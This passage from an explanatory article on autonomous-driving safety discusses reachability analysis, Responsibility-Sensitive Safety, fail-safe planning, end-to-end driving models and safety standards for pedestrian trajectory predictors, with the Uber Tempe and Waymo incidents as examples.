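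The other planner prepares several plans, each avoiding one or more of the predicted futures. The plans are identical for the first few steps, so the car can postpone choosing between them. A certified box for each future would fit into this design as an enlarged obstacle, though Bouzidi and colleagues did not test that. The conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues could add the verified shift to the distance it keeps.

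### Planning for every position a pedestrian could reach

*Reachability analysis* computes every position a pedestrian could reach, given a limit on her speed or acceleration, without predicting what she will probably do. The planner then keeps the car out of all those positions. If she can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, she could be anywhere within 9.6 m of her current position after 4.8 seconds. This circle covers 290 m², about 23 times the area of a circle with a radius of 2 m.

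The larger circle gives a stronger guarantee. It contains the woman herself as long as she moves no faster than 2 m/s, regardless of what any network predicts. It also requires only her current position, so a lost track does not affect it.

A short calculation shows how much caution this requires. Let w be her distance from the strip of road the car will drive over, u her top speed, v the car's speed, τ the delay before it brakes and a its braking. The car needs a distance of vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. Until it is that close to her, it can continue and still stop if she steps out. Once it is closer, it must pass her before she could reach the strip, which takes her at least w/u seconds. Dividing the stopping distance by v gives the condition for driving past at a constant speed:

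w ≥ u · (τ + v/(2a))

The table uses u = 2 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², and counts only collisions with the front of the car.

| Speed of the car | Smallest safe distance between the pedestrian and the car's path |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.0 m |
| 71 km/h, as in Tempe | 3.8 m |

In Tempe, this rule would have made the car brake. Two seconds before the impact, about the last moment the car could still have stopped, the woman was roughly 3 m from the point where it hit her, and at 2 m/s she could have covered 4 m. However, the rule works only if the software assumes that unidentified objects can move, and Uber's software treated them as stationary.

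The same rule would make ordinary driving almost impossible. To pass someone standing at the edge of a lane, 1.1 m from its side, the car would have to slow to about 2 km/h. If a child might run out at 3 m/s from between parked cars 1.5 m from the car's path, no speed would satisfy the rule, because she could reach the path in half a second and the delay before braking is at least that long.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, reduces this caution by limiting the worst case to reasonable behaviour. It turns rules such as keeping a safe distance and taking care where visibility is limited into formulas, with explicit assumptions about how fast others move, brake and react. If the assumptions hold and the car follows the formulas, it will not cause a collision. However, the car may still hit a child who runs faster than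 the assumed limit, and the proof would then establish only that the car was not to blame.

In 2020, Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich described a way to combine the two approaches. The car may follow an ambitious plan based on ordinary predictions, but only while it has a fail-safe manoeuvre that would avoid a collision whatever other road users lawfully do. Because that manoeuvre does not depend on the predictions, a wrong one mainly makes the ride slower and less comfortable. A robust predictor would therefore reduce unnecessary braking more than it reduced collisions.

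Unnecessary braking is also a safety risk. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed needless braking, and human-driven cars are rear-ended too. Still, Uber said it suppressed emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

Cars use predictors so that they can pass a person at the kerb at normal speed when that person will probably stay there. The person may still step into the road, and a robustness certificate protects the car only against misreading the track on which it bases the prediction.

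### Driving models without a separate predictor

End-to-end training makes this kind of certificate harder to apply, even when the system still outputs a recognisable prediction. In UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system, the prediction module receives learned embeddings instead of coordinates. No simple limit on those embeddings corresponds to keeping every position within 3 cm. A developer would have to define the permitted set in camera pixels or laser returns and propagate the bound through the perception network as well, which is far larger than any predictor in the pedestrian experiments.

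If a model outputs only the car's own path, that path could be certified in place of a predicted pedestrian path. This would be better in one respect, because a bound on the car's path would directly cover whether the car brakes. But the choice of which property to certify would matter even more than it does for pedestrian predictors.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares how far driving models' planned paths are from recorded ones with how well the models drive in simulation. The rank correlation was only −0.36 (p = 0.43). These values imply a sample of about seven models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. UniAD had the smallest path error of the models trained without distillation (learning from another model's outputs), but the second-worst driving score.

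The score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks planned paths for collisions, progress and similar criteria, correlated much more strongly with driving performance (rank correlation 0.90 across eight models). For an end-to-end model, a proof that no permitted input makes the planned path hit anyone would therefore probably be more useful than a proof that the path moves by less than a metre.

Separate predictors are still in use. Bouzidi and colleagues note that modular systems remain popular, partly because they are easier to interpret and validate, so being able to verify a predictor is a reason to keep one. In its request to Waymo, NHTSA also assumed that a modern robotaxi can show where it predicted other road users would go.

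### What standards and companies ask of a predictor

None of the main standards for automated driving requires a formal proof that a predictor is robust. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, as Uber's was in Tempe. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, test known and unknown scenarios, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI components. Robustness is one of the properties a developer may have to argue that a component has, and the developer can choose the method.

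UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover prediction, among other functions. A robustness certificate could serve as evidence for that part, but an assessor would want to know how its radius compares with the tracker's measured errors, and the published certificates for pedestrian predictors do not include that comparison.

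UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to roads closed to pedestrians but still includes a pedestrian test. The car must avoid a person who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. The test applies to the whole car, which can pass with any predictor or none. The UN's broader rules for automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, combine a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, road tests and monitoring in service.

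After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the lack of US federal safety standards for automated driving. It recommended that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit safety self-assessment reports, which were voluntary at the time. The recommendation concerned risk management and operator monitoring, not proofs about software.

Companies mainly publish crash statistics, test methods and frameworks for their safety cases. No company seems to have published a robustness certificate for the predictor in its cars. Waymo described developing, testing and validating its fix for the error with the towed pickup, and it began installing the fix nine days after the collisions.

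Computing time alone would not have stopped Waymo from certifying a new predictor in those nine days. Testing Trajectron++ with TrajPAC for a 99.9 per cent pass rate takes 43 days on one computer, so five computers could finish in time. MID is much slower and would need about 300. NHTSA estimates that Waymo had 3,067 cars with the software involved in the Santa Monica crash, and a company that can equip a fleet of that size can afford either number of computers.
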